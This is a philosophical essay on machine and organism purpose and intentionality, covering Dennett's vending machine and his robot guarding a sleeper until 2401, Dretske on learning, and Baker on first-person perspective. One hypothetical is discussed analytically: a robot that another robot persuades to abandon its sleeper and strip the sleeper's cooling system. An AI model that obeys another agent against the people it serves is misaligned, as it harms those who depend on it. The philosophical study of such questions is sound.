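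Moosavi doubts that a history of selection establishes a purpose, and borrows two examples from the philosopher Mark Bedau. In the first, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The stick stays because it creates the backwash, but nobody would say that it is there in order to do so. A defender of proper function can answer that the stick has no ancestors and no history of selection. That answer doesn't work for the second example, the crystals that form clay. They copy themselves, and populations of them can meet the conditions for natural selection, yet we don't normally say that they have purposes. The defender must either accept that clay crystals have functions or add a condition that trees meet and crystals don't. The first option may be acceptable, since having a function doesn't require much, but it means that having one brings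 a tree no closer to having a mind than it brings a clay crystal.

### Two kinds of design stance

Fodor's objection assumed that seeing something as designed means thinking of a designer. Vermaas and colleagues found that Dennett's writing both contradicts and supports this assumption. Dennett argued that the maker's intentions are irrelevant when someone buys an old flat iron to use as a doorstop. But when he predicted a chess computer's moves from its design, he seems to have meant the design its programmers intended, and predicting from that design already involves treating the programmers as rational agents.

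Vermaas and colleagues therefore divided the design stance in two. In the teleological design stance, one assumes only that a thing has a purpose and that its parts have functions that serve that purpose. In the intentional designer stance, one also assumes that a rational agent gave the thing that purpose and those functions, and one uses the agent's beliefs and goals to make predictions.

Engineers need to consider both what a device does and what its designers intended. Investigators of a gas tank explosion may conclude that an electrical switch gave off a spark and so functioned as a detonator, without supposing that anyone designed it to be one. But European customers who wonder why a website asks separately for their country and their state will do better to consider what the people who wrote the software assumed.

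We can take either stance towards the thermostat. A householder can work out that the metal strip is for sensing cold and the switch is for turning on the heating without thinking about the engineer. If she lives in Singapore and wonders why the dial has a frost setting, she should think about the engineer, who presumably included it for customers whose pipes might freeze.

The teleological design stance also works for the tree. Someone who assumes that the roots are for drawing up water can predict that the leaves will wilt if a builder cuts through the roots. Assuming a designer as well doesn't improve the prediction. The closest thing in a tree to the frost setting would be a trait that no longer has any use, such as thorns that kept off a browsing animal that is now extinct. The animal's effect on the tree's ancestors explains the thorns, without reference to anyone's beliefs about the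 animal.

The tree example exposes a weak step in the designer-intent reading. People can make sense of a tree by assuming that it has a design, even though no designer's intentions lie behind it. They often make sense of machines the same way, but this doesn't show that they are relying on the designer's intentions.

Vermaas and colleagues define their teleological stance in a way that leaves the tree without a purpose of its own. They adopt Searle's view that functions exist only because somebody assigns them in light of that person's values or purposes, and they say that whoever makes the prediction does the assigning. The tree's purpose then comes from an observer instead of a maker. Proper function avoids this problem because it depends on the history of roots, which is the same whether or not anyone takes an interest in it.

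The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker had raised a related problem about malfunction, which Vermaas and colleagues admit their distinction doesn't solve. She argued that what counts as a malfunction in an artifact depends on what its designers or users intended. If the same is true of organisms, nature cannot have designed them without intentions. If it isn't, organisms and artifacts need different accounts. And if malfunction doesn't depend on intentions in either, the design stance may collapse into the physical one. The idea of proper function suggests a way to accept this last option and deny the collapse. A root's function of taking up water is a fact about its history, whereas predictions from the physical stance are based on a thing's present state.

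### Ends of its own

On the proper-function account, a root and a thermostat's switch have purposes in much the same way. Each is there because of what such things do, whether it was selected by drought or by an engineer. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) object that this leaves out what is special about organisms. In their view, natural selection plays the same role as a designer, so it explains only the kind of purpose a designer can give, not an organism's having ends of its own. They add that selection could not be the source of those ends, since organisms must already be struggling to survive before selection can favour some over others.

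Nicholson defends this position most fully. A machine is extrinsically purposive, meaning that it works towards an end outside itself that is useful to its maker or user. An organism is intrinsically purposive, because it acts on its own behalf and its only ultimate end is to maintain its own organisation. Nicholson bases this distinction on how their parts are related. The parts of both depend on one another to work, but only an organism's parts also produce and maintain one another. A tree's leaves make the sugar that feeds its roots, its roots supply water to the leaves, and the tree grows more of both. A machine needs someone else to assemble it and to find and replace failed parts.

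He concludes that machines have functions but organisms do not, although the parts of organisms do. An elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, but the elephant itself has no function. The pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner work, and the air conditioner in turn benefits its owner. Maher makes a similar contrast between a water wheel, which the miller deals with when it goes wrong, and a plant, which deals with problems in its own roots or shoots.

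By this measure, a spruce ranks above the best chess computer. The spruce is bad at almost everything we would call thinking, but it does better when it reaches the light and may die if it doesn't. The computer gains nothing by winning, and it can't replace its own fan when the fan fails. Dennett ranks them the other way round, because the intentional stance predicts far more of what the computer does.

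The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler give the most effective reply, which Moosavi describes. Paul Taylor had argued that a machine's goals are derivative and a living thing's are original. Basl and Sandler say "derivative" might mean that a thing exists only to serve somebody else, or that we cannot explain its goals without mentioning somebody else's intentions. Farm animals show that neither would deprive a thing of ends of its own. Breeders produced sheep for human use, and we have to mention the breeders' intentions to explain why the sheep are as they are, but a broken leg is still bad for the sheep. Basl and Sandler also point to organisms that synthetic biologists have designed. Basl accepts that artifacts therefore have interests too, though he thinks these interests carry no moral weight.

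Nicholson can accept what they say about the sheep. He writes that when people domesticate an organism they give it extra functions, and he doesn't suggest that it stops acting for itself. On his view, whether a thing has ends of its own depends on how it maintains itself, so his argument doesn't support the designer-intent reading. If a laboratory designed every gene of a bacterium, the bacterium would have a maker and a job, but also ends of its own. A machine that could regenerate its own parts might have them too. The thermostat and the chess computer would fail to qualify because they can't maintain themselves, not because somebody built them.

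A more awkward question for Nicholson is whether anything can be good for a thing just because the thing maintains itself. Some critics point out that flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves. The heat of a candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, but hardly anyone thinks that blowing out the candle harms the flame. Moosavi argues that facts about what causes a thing to exist or persist don't show what is good for it. A heart's pumping helps to keep the heart going, but in her view this doesn't show that pumping is good for the heart or for anyone else.

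She prefers to treat claims about function as evaluative, so anyone who says that roots are for absorbing nutrients is already saying that they are supposed to serve the tree's development or survival. This excludes flames and thermostats, but she concedes that it limits what the argument can achieve. It is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that only creatures with feelings have interests, because that person will deny that a tree has any good for its roots to serve.

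If Nicholson is right about everything, the spruce has a good of its own, which is one thing people mean when they say that a purpose belongs to a thing. It does not follow that the spruce intends anything, because water is good for a tree whether or not the tree is committed to getting it.

### A purpose that is not a reason

Dretske's distinction between biological and psychological explanation helps identify what is missing. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he accepted that electrical and chemical events set off an animal's behaviour, but argued that how the animal represents the world can still help to explain why those events lead to that behaviour, as one of its structuring causes. When it does, we can explain the behaviour psychologically, by the animal's reasons.

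When light reaches an oat seedling from one side, it sets off changes in the stem that make it bend. Light has this effect because of what happened to the seedling's ancestors. Nothing the seedling itself registered about its surroundings helped to set up the connection. So the bending has a purpose, which is to get more light, but that purpose is not the seedling's reason for bending. Digestion also has a purpose, but people don't digest food for a reason. *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013) places the behaviour of plants between processes like digestion and the mental lives of animals like wolves.

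The essay *two kinds of purposive action* separates behaviour that occurs because it is reasonable from behaviour that occurs because the agent takes it to be reasonable. Growing towards the light is reasonable for an ivy, and this helps to explain why ivies do it, but we have no grounds for thinking that the ivy takes it to be reasonable. *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* defends the view that plants sense things without ever having an impression of them as distinct from themselves. If that is right, an ivy can respond to the light from a window across the room without having any impression of the window.

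Okasha describes a test, proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, for something like a reason in animals. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then uses conditioning to make the food less attractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. If it stops, its pressing depended on wanting the food. Dickinson also required that the animal be able to learn when a different action has started to bring the reward. He argued that rats meet both conditions, though Okasha thinks the second is too strict. An experimenter can take away an ivy's light, but it is hard to imagine what would count as making light less attractive to the ivy.

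Dretske relied on learning to give an animal reasons of its own, so his account groups the tree with the thermostat. In both, the connection between cold or light and the response was in place before either did anything. Nicholson's distinction groups the tree with animals. The two classifications don't conflict, because Nicholson was asking whom a purpose benefits and Dretske was asking what explains the behaviour.

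But Dretske's emphasis on learning seems too strong. A piping plover will pretend to have a broken wing to lead a predator away from its young, and it adjusts the performance to where the predator is and how it moves. Carolyn Ristau, who studied these birds, argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. Suppose a plover could do this the first time a fox appeared, without having learned any of it. On Dretske's view, leading the fox away could not then be the bird's own reason, because natural selection would have arranged the whole performance. It would be odd to withdraw Ristau's explanation just because the behavior was unlearned, when the bird is watching the fox and changing what it does to keep the fox following.

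## Dennett's vending machine and the robot that guards its sleeping maker

In 1985 Dennett was discussing mental error with Fodor and some other philosophers, and suggested starting with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a worthless slug as a coin. Fodor replied at once that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such artifacts have only derived intentionality, the aboutness that a thing gets from the people who make or use it. Until then, Dennett had assumed that Fodor agreed with him. Dennett's answer relies on two thought experiments, one about the vending machine and one about a robot that looks after its maker for four centuries.

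### The same state in another country

The machine sells soft drinks in the United States and contains a device that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. Dennett calls the device a "two-bitser", after the American slang for 25 cents. A coin that passes its tests puts the device into a state he calls Q. It sometimes rejects a good quarter, and it reliably accepts certain slugs, which he calls objects of kind K. Engineers could fit a more sensitive detector, but trickier slugs might then appear, and at some point tolerating the losses is cheaper.

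The detector responds to physical properties such as weight and diameter, so any object with the right ones affects it in the same way. Going by the physics alone, we could call it a quarter detector that makes mistakes with slugs, or a detector of quarters and slugs that makes no mistakes. According to Dennett, we are entitled to call it a quarter detector only because its designers, builders, owners and users intend it to be one.

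Now suppose that someone ships the machine to Panama, where a local company installs it without changing anything inside. American mints struck the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 from the stock they used for quarters. The coins have a different design, but a standard vending machine responds to them as it does to quarters.

| Object in the slot | What the machine does | In the United States | In Panama |
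|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Accepts it | Correct | Error |
| Quarter-balboa | Accepts it | Error | Correct |
| Slug of kind K | Accepts it | Error | Error |
| US quarter that fails the tests | Rejects it | Error | Correct |

The machine does the same thing with each object in both countries, but different responses count as errors because the new owner wants different coins. The two coins were worth the same at the official exchange rate, so another owner might happily take either. Her machine could have identical parts and would make no mistake by accepting either coin.

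It is less clear when the change happens. Suppose the machine has worked in America for ten years, and its counter still reads 1,435,792 when the first customer in Panama puts in a quarter-balboa. Has the machine correctly detected a quarter-balboa, or has it wrongly registered a quarter, the coin it has always been used to detect? Dennett thinks the answer depends on how the machine came to Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, then detecting them is already its proper function, and it detected the first one correctly. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing. Someone may notice straight away that it is useful and start using it to detect quarter-balboas, and from then on its states are about them.

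This is a problem for the designer-intent reading as it stands, since the American engineers may never learn that their machine has moved. A defender can reply that a machine's purpose comes from its makers or its users, and that the two-bitser still has none of its own. That is surely right for this machine, which accepts the same objects wherever it is and does not register which coins its owner wants. But the defender has now conceded that a purpose fixed in the factory can lapse without any change to the machine. The new purpose here comes from another person, so the example leaves open whether one could ever come from a machine.

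### What a maker's intention settles

Many philosophers who write about artifacts accept a thesis that sounds like the designer-intent reading. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, defends a version on which a thing belongs to a given kind of artifact only if somebody intended to make a thing of that kind and succeeded. To make a chair, a carpenter has to intend to make a chair. Having just any intention among the causes isn't enough, because the chair also depends causally on the decision of the carpenter's great-grandparents to have a child. The attempt also has to succeed. Someone who pushes dirt into a little pile, meaning it to be a chair, has not made a chair.

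Under the thesis, the two-bitser need not remain a quarter detector, because Juvshik counts appropriation as a way of making things. If I carry a piece of driftwood home from the beach and set it up as a wine rack, I have made a wine rack, even though I have only moved the wood and put it to use. Thinking of it as a wine rack would not be enough, and neither would a passing use. A coffee mug that holds down some papers for an afternoon is still a mug. Appropriating an existing artifact is probably harder than appropriating a natural object, and it often requires other people to accept the new use, but customers in Panama would presumably do so as soon as they got their drinks. On this account, the franchise-holder made a quarter-balboa detector by choosing and installing the machine, while the machine that arrived by mistake is not yet one. Dennett reached the same verdicts about both machines.

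The two philosophers disagree more about things that nobody has appropriated. Spencer Silver tried to make a strong industrial adhesive but got one that wouldn't hold things together permanently. About ten years later, Art Fry thought of putting it on the back of pieces of paper. In Juvshik's view, Post-it note adhesive didn't exist until Fry intended to make Post-it notes, and if all intelligent life had died out before then, it would never have existed.

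Dennett gives less authority to makers and users. Someone trying to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, and Dennett denies that there must be a single right answer about what it is for. He adds that the franchise-holder may be a fool, and that what a thing does well is often a more reliable guide to its function. This is hard to reconcile with his verdict on the first Panamanian coin, which depended entirely on why the franchise-holder had chosen the machine. If that choice is just another event to interpret, the first coin's meaning is less settled than he suggested.

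The thesis about artifacts also leaves more room for machine intentions than it seems to, because it is only about what makes something a chair or a coin detector. Juvshik treats the question of whether an artifact can intend anything separately. The question comes up because an automated factory can produce frozen yogurt without any person making it. If simple programs run the factory, its designers are making yogurt indirectly, and the intention is theirs. But if a sufficiently sophisticated AI ran the factory, the intention would be the AI's own. Juvshik thought in 2021 that no such AI existed but that one probably would soon. For a less sophisticated program that had taught itself to make yogurt, he thought the answer would depend on which theory of mind we accept.

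An AI of this kind would be both an artifact and a maker of artifacts. Even if it were a yogurt-making machine only because its designers intended to build one, it would still intend to make yogurt. So we can accept that makers determine what kind of thing a machine is without concluding that all its purposes are theirs.

### A machine to last until 2401

In his other thought experiment, Dennett imagines a person who wants to experience life in the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by lying in a hibernation capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years, and the sleeper can't count on remote descendants to provide them. One solution is a fixed installation in a place with plenty of water and sunlight, but somebody might build a freeway there. The alternative is to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move out of danger and look for new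 sources of energy. Dennett observes that plants and animals correspond roughly to these two solutions.

The sleeper chooses the robot. Nobody will be awake to guide it, so it has to make its own plans as circumstances change. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for fuel, fresh water and lubricants, and estimate quickly whether an alliance is worth the risk. Its ultimate goal is to preserve the sleeper. It works out subsidiary goals from that one and its present situation. Some of these may take a century to achieve, and some will be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade it to put a different mission first, so that it acts against the sleeper's interests or destroys itself.

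The robot also monitors its internal states and can report on them. We find out what the two-bitser's state means by asking what its owner wants, but the robot's owner is unconscious and has had no opinions since the capsule closed. Dennett thinks the robot's reports are probably the best evidence we could easily get about what its states mean.

Suppose that in 2250 the robot spends thirty years diverting a river to drive a turbine. A defender of the designer-intent reading can say that the purpose is still the sleeper's. The sleeper never thought about the river, but did want a machine that would do whatever it took to keep the capsule running. This is plausible, and we say similar things about an employee who shows initiative.

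But suppose the robot meets another robot, which persuades it to protect a different capsule, and it starts stripping its own sleeper's cooling system for parts. This is clearly not the sleeper's purpose. The defender might call it a malfunction, and by the sleeper's standards it is. But a thermostat with a stuck switch just keeps the heat on, whereas this robot still finds fuel, avoids danger and replaces plans that fail, all for the sake of the other capsule. We would predict its behaviour much better by ascribing the new goal to it than the old one. So the goal is the robot's own, at least in the sense that the robot pursues it against its maker's wishes. The idea came from another robot, but people also get many of their goals by persuasion.

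Fodor and Searle could accept all of this, because their objection is about meaning. They would say that the robot has only derived intentionality, however well we can predict its behavior, and that it only behaves as if it were planning or deciding.

### The argument from genes

Dennett replies that the same reasoning would apply to us. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Set out in steps, the argument is:

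1. The robot's states have meaning only because of a design that serves something else, the sleeper's survival.
2. Anything whose states get their meaning in that way has only derived intentionality.
3. Natural selection designed human beings as machines for preserving their genes.
4. Human thoughts have meaning only because of that design.
5. So human beings have only derived intentionality too.

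Anyone who thinks that human thoughts have original intentionality must reject one of these steps. The obvious one to reject is the principle that a design serving something else can only produce derived intentionality. But that principle was the reason for denying original intentionality to the robot, so rejecting it removes that reason too. Dennett accepts the conclusion that human thoughts have only derived intentionality. In his view, a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper, and the items on both get their meaning from the part they play in a larger scheme of purposes.

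Dennett considers the objection that genes have purposes only metaphorically, so they can't be the source of literal meaning in us. He answers that genes benefit from the design, but natural selection does the designing, and it can favour a trait for one of its effects and not for another. Cells have proofreading enzymes, for example, because correcting errors helped their ancestors. There is a reason for what these enzymes do, even though nobody ever had that reason in mind.

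This may be enough to give the enzyme a function, but it doesn't show that our thoughts get their meaning from something else. A printed word gets its meaning from people who already mean something by it, and the sleeper already had a purpose when the robot was built. Natural selection has no meanings or purposes to give, and Dennett himself says that the process contains no representation at all. If so, nothing was about anything until there were organisms, and the aboutness of their states would be original by the usual definition, since it didn't come from any maker, user or interpreter. Dennett moves from a designer who has purposes to a process that has none, and uses the word "design" for both.

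Dennett could reply that meanings cannot be borrowed from earlier ones without end. He thinks it is an advantage of his view that the borrowing stops at something blind, and says that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is natural selection's. An opponent can accept this history and still prefer to keep the word "original" for the intentionality of the first creatures that had thoughts. The choice of word matters only because of what it implies about the robot, which, unlike us, had a designer who thought about what it should do.

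Dennett admits that this is a difference, because natural selection has no foresight. But nobody could foresee four centuries of dangers, so the sleeper had to build a machine that could plan. In 2250 only the robot is planning what to do about the river. Dennett says that human beings gained foresight by being able to represent their reasons, and the sleeper needed the robot to have foresight too. So our purposes may be our own because nobody planned what we would do, but it doesn't follow that the robot is only carrying out the sleeper's plan and has no purposes of its own.

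A better objection is that where a purpose came from doesn't settle who has it now, as with the woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor. People sometimes decide not to have children, whatever would be best for their genes, and Dennett agrees that we can learn to ignore the goal for which natural selection built us and choose our own. So even if our intentionality is derived in his sense, our purposes don't belong to our genes. But someone who says this about people can't say that the robot's purposes must belong to the sleeper because the sleeper built it, so the objection weakens the designer-intent reading more than it weakens Dennett's position.

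None of this shows that the robot really has intentions. Searle could still say that it understands nothing because it is only running a program, whoever wrote the program. A defender of the designer-intent reading could say that a conscious designer matters in a way that natural selection does not. But they would have to explain why, given that the robot has been making its own plans for centuries. It is not enough to say that something designed the robot to serve an end other than its own, because according to Dawkins the same is true of us.

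### Horses and schmorses

Dennett suspects that people resist the argument because of what it implies about their own minds. The two-bitser's state came to mean something different without any change inside the machine. If we are like the two-bitser, we have no special authority over what our own thoughts mean, and there may be no fact about exactly what they mean.

Dennett imagines a man called Jones being taken to a planet just like Earth except that it has schmorses where we have horses. Only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell them apart. Jones looks out of the window and sees a schmorse. Does he mistakenly believe he is seeing a horse, or correctly believe he is seeing a schmorse? Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about this, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there is no more of a fact here than about the two-bitser.

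Many people will find this hard to accept. Dennett quotes the philosopher Saul Kripke calling it bizarre to suggest that we lack direct access to what we mean by "plus". Kripke is setting out a reply that he thinks Wittgenstein would make to a sceptic. But a reader could reject Dennett's claim about Jones and still accept his comparison between people and the robot, since there could be definite facts about what both of them mean. A reader could also accept the claim about Jones and still think that he has intentions. If Jones resolves to go out and feed the animal, the intention to feed it is his own, whether or not there is a fact about which species he has in mind. The same would be true of a robot that couldn't tell two kinds of fuel apart.

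### Learning as a source of meaning

Dretske took a position between Searle's and Dennett's. He thought existing computers lacked something essential to being a rational agent, but he didn't think this was because somebody had made them. When Dennett put the case of the robot to him, he wrote back, "I think we could (logically) create an artifact that acquired original intentionality". He thought we couldn't create one that already had it when it was made.

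The reason lies in his account of error. When a doorbell is working properly, its ringing indicates that someone is pressing the button. When a short circuit sets it off, the ringing no longer indicates this, so what Dretske calls its natural meaning is never false. To call the ring a false signal, we need some idea of what it is supposed to indicate. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, explains that this is hard because a theory has to separate false representations from things that are not representations at all. She and Dretske both use functions to do this, while Fodor does not accept this approach. But people gave the doorbell its function, and Dretske thought that this tainted its meaning with their purposes, so he needed functions that nobody had assigned.

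He thought that learning could provide them. Suppose a creature's internal state C reliably indicates some condition F in its surroundings, and a movement M brings a reward when F is present. As Ludwig explains the account, the creature learns to make the movement when it is in that state, so C comes to cause M because C indicates F. Indicating F is now C's function, and if C occurs without F, it misrepresents the situation. Stich notes that Dretske regards a state that represents something and helps to control behaviour in this way as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

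Suppose the robot's engineers gave it a vibration sensor to check its own bearings. In its first few decades the robot gets caught in several floods, and each time the sensor picks up a low rumble a few minutes before the water arrives. The robot learns to move uphill whenever it detects that rumble. The engineers gave the sensor the function of detecting worn bearings, but the robot's own experience has given the sensor the function of warning about floods. If a convoy of trucks later sends the robot uphill, the robot has made a mistake about a flood, by a standard that no engineer set.

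The engineers decided what the robot would find rewarding, presumably whatever kept the sleeper safe. But natural selection similarly shaped what animals find rewarding, so Dretske can hardly count this against the robot. Whether training a neural network counts as learning in his sense is a separate question. The two-bitser doesn't meet his condition at all, because accepting coins never changes what its state causes.

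Dretske also hoped that learning would explain why a state means one definite thing. Robert Cummins discusses this in the chapter after *Covariance II*, using Dretske's example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets lead the bacteria down towards mud with little oxygen and away from surface water, where the oxygen would kill them. Southern bacteria have reversed magnets, so one moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. Its mechanism, like the two-bitser's, is the same but in a new place. We could say that the magnet misrepresented where the safe water was, but we could equally say that its job was only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, which it did perfectly.

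Dretske thought that this choice disappears once a creature can learn to use new cues. If it finds safe water by magnetism, then by temperature, and then by some other sign it has learned to associate with these, there is no fixed list of signs for its internal state to be about. Only the safe water stays the same, so that must be what the state indicates. The robot could likewise learn that a sudden change in air pressure often comes before a flood. Its state would then be about floods, since it would no longer depend on any one kind of vibration.

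### When the learning stops

Fodor objected that Dretske's account depends on a sharp line between the time when a creature is learning and the time after the meaning of its state is fixed. If the convoy of trucks passes while the robot is still learning about the rumble, then the rumble has never indicated floods alone, and the robot may have learned to detect "floods or trucks". If the convoy passes a day after the learning ends, the robot has mistaken the trucks for a flood. As Dennett reports it, Fodor wondered whether a whistle blows to signal the end of practice.

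Cummins makes the problem worse by pointing out, in the chapter that follows *Covariance II*, that creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If a learning period counts only when the state becomes a perfect indicator, there may be no learning periods at all. Carol Slater's dissertation *Naturalizing Semantics* also concludes that learning doesn't give Dretske the possibility of error he needs. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, agrees that Dretske's combination of reliable correlation and function fails to produce representation, though he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory.

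Dretske wanted learning to give each state a definite meaning, but it can't do that without a definite end to the learning. We can say that the robot's state is roughly about floods, but not whether it is about floods alone or about anything that makes the ground shake in the same way. A rough answer may still be enough to decide whose purpose the state serves, because the engineers didn't give the sensor the job of warning about floods, wherever we say the learning stopped. Fodor's objection therefore counts much more against Dretske's claim about definite meaning than against his claim that a machine can acquire a meaning its makers never gave it.

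Fodor's own theory is meant to explain meaning without relying on functions or learning. A cow sometimes makes him say "horse", but only because horses do, and horses would still make him say it if cows never did. So "horse" means horse, and saying it about a cow is a mistake. The two-bitser seems to have no meaning of its own by this test. Any adjustment that stopped it from accepting quarter-balboas would also stop it from accepting quarters, so its responses to the two coins lack the one-way dependence found in his responses to cows and horses.

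Fodor would presumably want that result, but *Covariance II* suggests that some human thoughts would fail the test too. If people can't tell shrews from mice, anything that stopped shrews from making them think "mouse" might also stop mice from doing so. Yet these people can still think about mice. So the two-bitser's failure to distinguish two coins isn't enough to prevent it from meaning one of them.

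### The newly hatched cuckoo

Fodor also complained that Dretske's theory leaves out anything a creature represents without having learned to. Dretske accepted this and, in letters that Dennett quotes, denied that there are any innate beliefs. He said that we use reasons to explain behaviour that a creature has learned during its own life.

A baby cuckoo is a good test of this claim. It hatches in the nest of another species and immediately tries to roll any other eggs over the edge. If they hatched, the chicks would compete with it for its adoptive parents' attention. The cuckoo has had no time to learn this behaviour and surely has no idea what it is for, but Dennett thinks the behaviour still has an obvious rationale. The question is how far this rationale belongs to the bird, and how far it is "free-floating", meaning that it explains why cuckoos behave this way without the cuckoo understanding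 it. At the other extreme, Dennett puts a cool-headed murderer who knows exactly what he is doing and why. Dretske draws a sharp line between such cases, while Dennett sees many degrees between them.

The purpose of the cuckoo's behaviour is its own in the sense that the cuckoo benefits from it. That doesn't show that the cuckoo is trying to get rid of rivals, but we could investigate this by changing what is in the nest. We would have little reason to credit it with that aim if it pushed out pebbles as readily as eggs, and more reason if it ignored pebbles and broken eggs and tried a new method whenever an egg got stuck. The piping plover would do better on this kind of test, and a bird could pass it without having learned the behaviour.

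Dennett also argues that Dretske has no good reason to exclude unlearned behaviour. If trial and error during one creature's life can give an internal state a function, so can trial and error over the life of a species. Dretske might reply that when the robot learned about floods, its own experience changed what it did, whereas the cuckoo had no part in what happened to its ancestors. That difference is a reason to call the robot's knowledge of floods its own achievement, but it is less clearly a reason to deny that the cuckoo has beliefs.

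Suppose a second person decides to sleep until 2401 and makes an exact copy of the first robot, including everything it has learned. On the copy's first day, the ground rumbles and both robots move uphill. According to Dretske's condition, the first robot believes a flood is coming, while the copy only behaves as if it does. He could say that the copy inherits the belief because the first robot learned it, but then it would be hard to explain why a cuckoo can't inherit a belief from its ancestors. If he says instead that the copy must learn for itself, then it won't believe a flood is coming until it has been through a flood or two, even though it has moved uphill in response to the rumbling since its first day.

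## The planning robot and the argument that computers cannot act

Suppose Dretske was right that a robot can learn its way to meanings its makers never gave it. It might then have beliefs about floods and still intend nothing. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, took roughly this position. For the sake of argument, she allowed that computers have thoughts, in the weak sense of internal states with a content such as "2 + 2 = 4". She did not allow them intentions, and argued as follows:

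1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Anything that forms intentions must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines do not have one.
4. So machines are not agents.

Baker treated the first premise as a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers also recognise non-intentional kinds of agency. Someone might credit a thermostat with one of these, but that would not give it an intention, so the other two premises matter more. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) points out that the third premise needs strengthening. Baker meant that computers can't act, so she had to show that no machine could ever have a first-person perspective, which is harder than showing that none has one now.

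### Oedipus and the sheep farmer

In the Greek legend, Oedipus orders a search for the man who killed Laius, the previous king, without knowing that he himself is the killer. When he says "Find the killer of Laius", he is talking about himself, but he isn't thinking of himself as "I". For Baker, a first-person perspective is the ability to think of oneself as "I", without relying on any name or description. It is irreducible because no thought about a person who happens to be oneself can replace it.

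Her longer example is about J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire whose kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He loses his memory, finds work on a sheep farm and reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but doesn't believe that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery, around the time the newspaper reports that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is a pauper.

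The difference affects what he does. If the newspaper had reported that J. Johnson could save his fortune by calling his bank before noon, the farmer would have turned the page. He would have called only if he had realised that he himself was J. Johnson.

Baker took her account of intention from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do A is to be disposed to think and endorse "I shall do A". Castañeda called the content of such a thought a "practition", to distinguish it from a proposition. "I shall go home" can be a prediction, which I might make with regret while the police drive me there. As a practition, it moves me to go home. I have to endorse the thought, not just picture myself going home. The thought also has to be about me as "I", since "J. Johnson shall go home" would not have got the farmer out of his chair. This is the main support for the second premise.

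Some intentions seem to be about other people, as when Jake intends for Dan to go home. Baker answered that, so far as this is an intention at all, Jake intends to do something himself that will lead to Dan's going, such as telling him to. She added that intentions depend on beliefs about oneself. To intend to make the world safe for democracy, for example, Woodrow Wilson had to believe that he could influence other nations, and he could not believe that the outcome was settled whatever he did.

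### What a computer's "I" refers to

A computer can print "I am in state S", and the "I" refers to that computer. Baker compared this with a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me". She thought "I" works differently when people use it. If Smith says, "I have heartburn," she may be wrong about the heartburn, since it could be a mild heart attack, but nobody could correct her by saying that the heartburn is really Ralph's.

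Baker then imagined a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q tells the two apart in the third person, but whenever an answer calls for "I", it answers as if it were R. Since Q's "I" can refer to the wrong machine, she concluded that a computer uses "I" as just another name. A self-defrosting refrigerator, she wrote, likewise makes no distinction between defrosting itself and defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself.

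The example of Q proves less than she wanted it to. Small children sometimes say "you" when they mean themselves, and nobody infers that they have no point of view. Q shows that a machine, like a parrot, can produce the word "I" without the perspective that normally goes with it, but not that every machine must lack that perspective.

Baker needed a further argument to rule out all machines. She took a program to be a set of instructions that turns separate items of input into output by rules. To program a first-person perspective, somebody would need a rule for getting from facts about a person to thoughts about "me", and she argued that no such rule exists. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he had killed Laius. Even if he had, he would have started from a thought about himself, "I killed a man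 at a crossroads". So inference can produce new first-person thoughts only from existing ones.

Baker concluded that computers cannot lie, make promises, be malevolent or even try to avoid mistakes, and that a computer "can never have a will of its own". A defender of the designer-intent reading would welcome this conclusion, but Baker reached it for a different reason. She held that a computer lacks intentions because it can't think of itself as "I", and that it would lack them even if nobody had designed it.

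### Davidson's passenger and Bratman's planner

Berkich prefers the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of intention to Castañeda's. Davidson's account does not use the word "I". Suppose a woman boards a bus with the intention of visiting her sister. On Davidson's account, she has a pro-attitude towards the visit, meaning that she wants to make it or thinks it would be good or dutiful. She also believes that boarding the bus will get her there, and the attitude and the belief together cause her to board it "in the right way".

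Berkich explains the last condition with a variation on an example of Davidson's. Smith boards a plane marked "London", intending to fly to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a shy hijacker diverts it to England without any of the passengers noticing. Smith wanted to reach London, England, this desire made him board the plane, and he arrived there. But he got there by luck, so his desire did not cause his arrival in the right way. Davidson never explained the phrase "in the right way" further, as *Davidson on Pure Intending* notes, though most people can recognise the wrong way when they see it.

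Baker could object that the first person is still implied, even though the word "I" no longer appears. The woman must believe that *she* will get to her sister's by boarding the bus, and that looks like a first-person belief. Berkich replies that someone can have a belief about themselves without thinking of themselves as "I". A machine could believe, of the thing that is in fact itself, that turning left will take it to the target. It would need some way of representing itself, but not self-consciousness.

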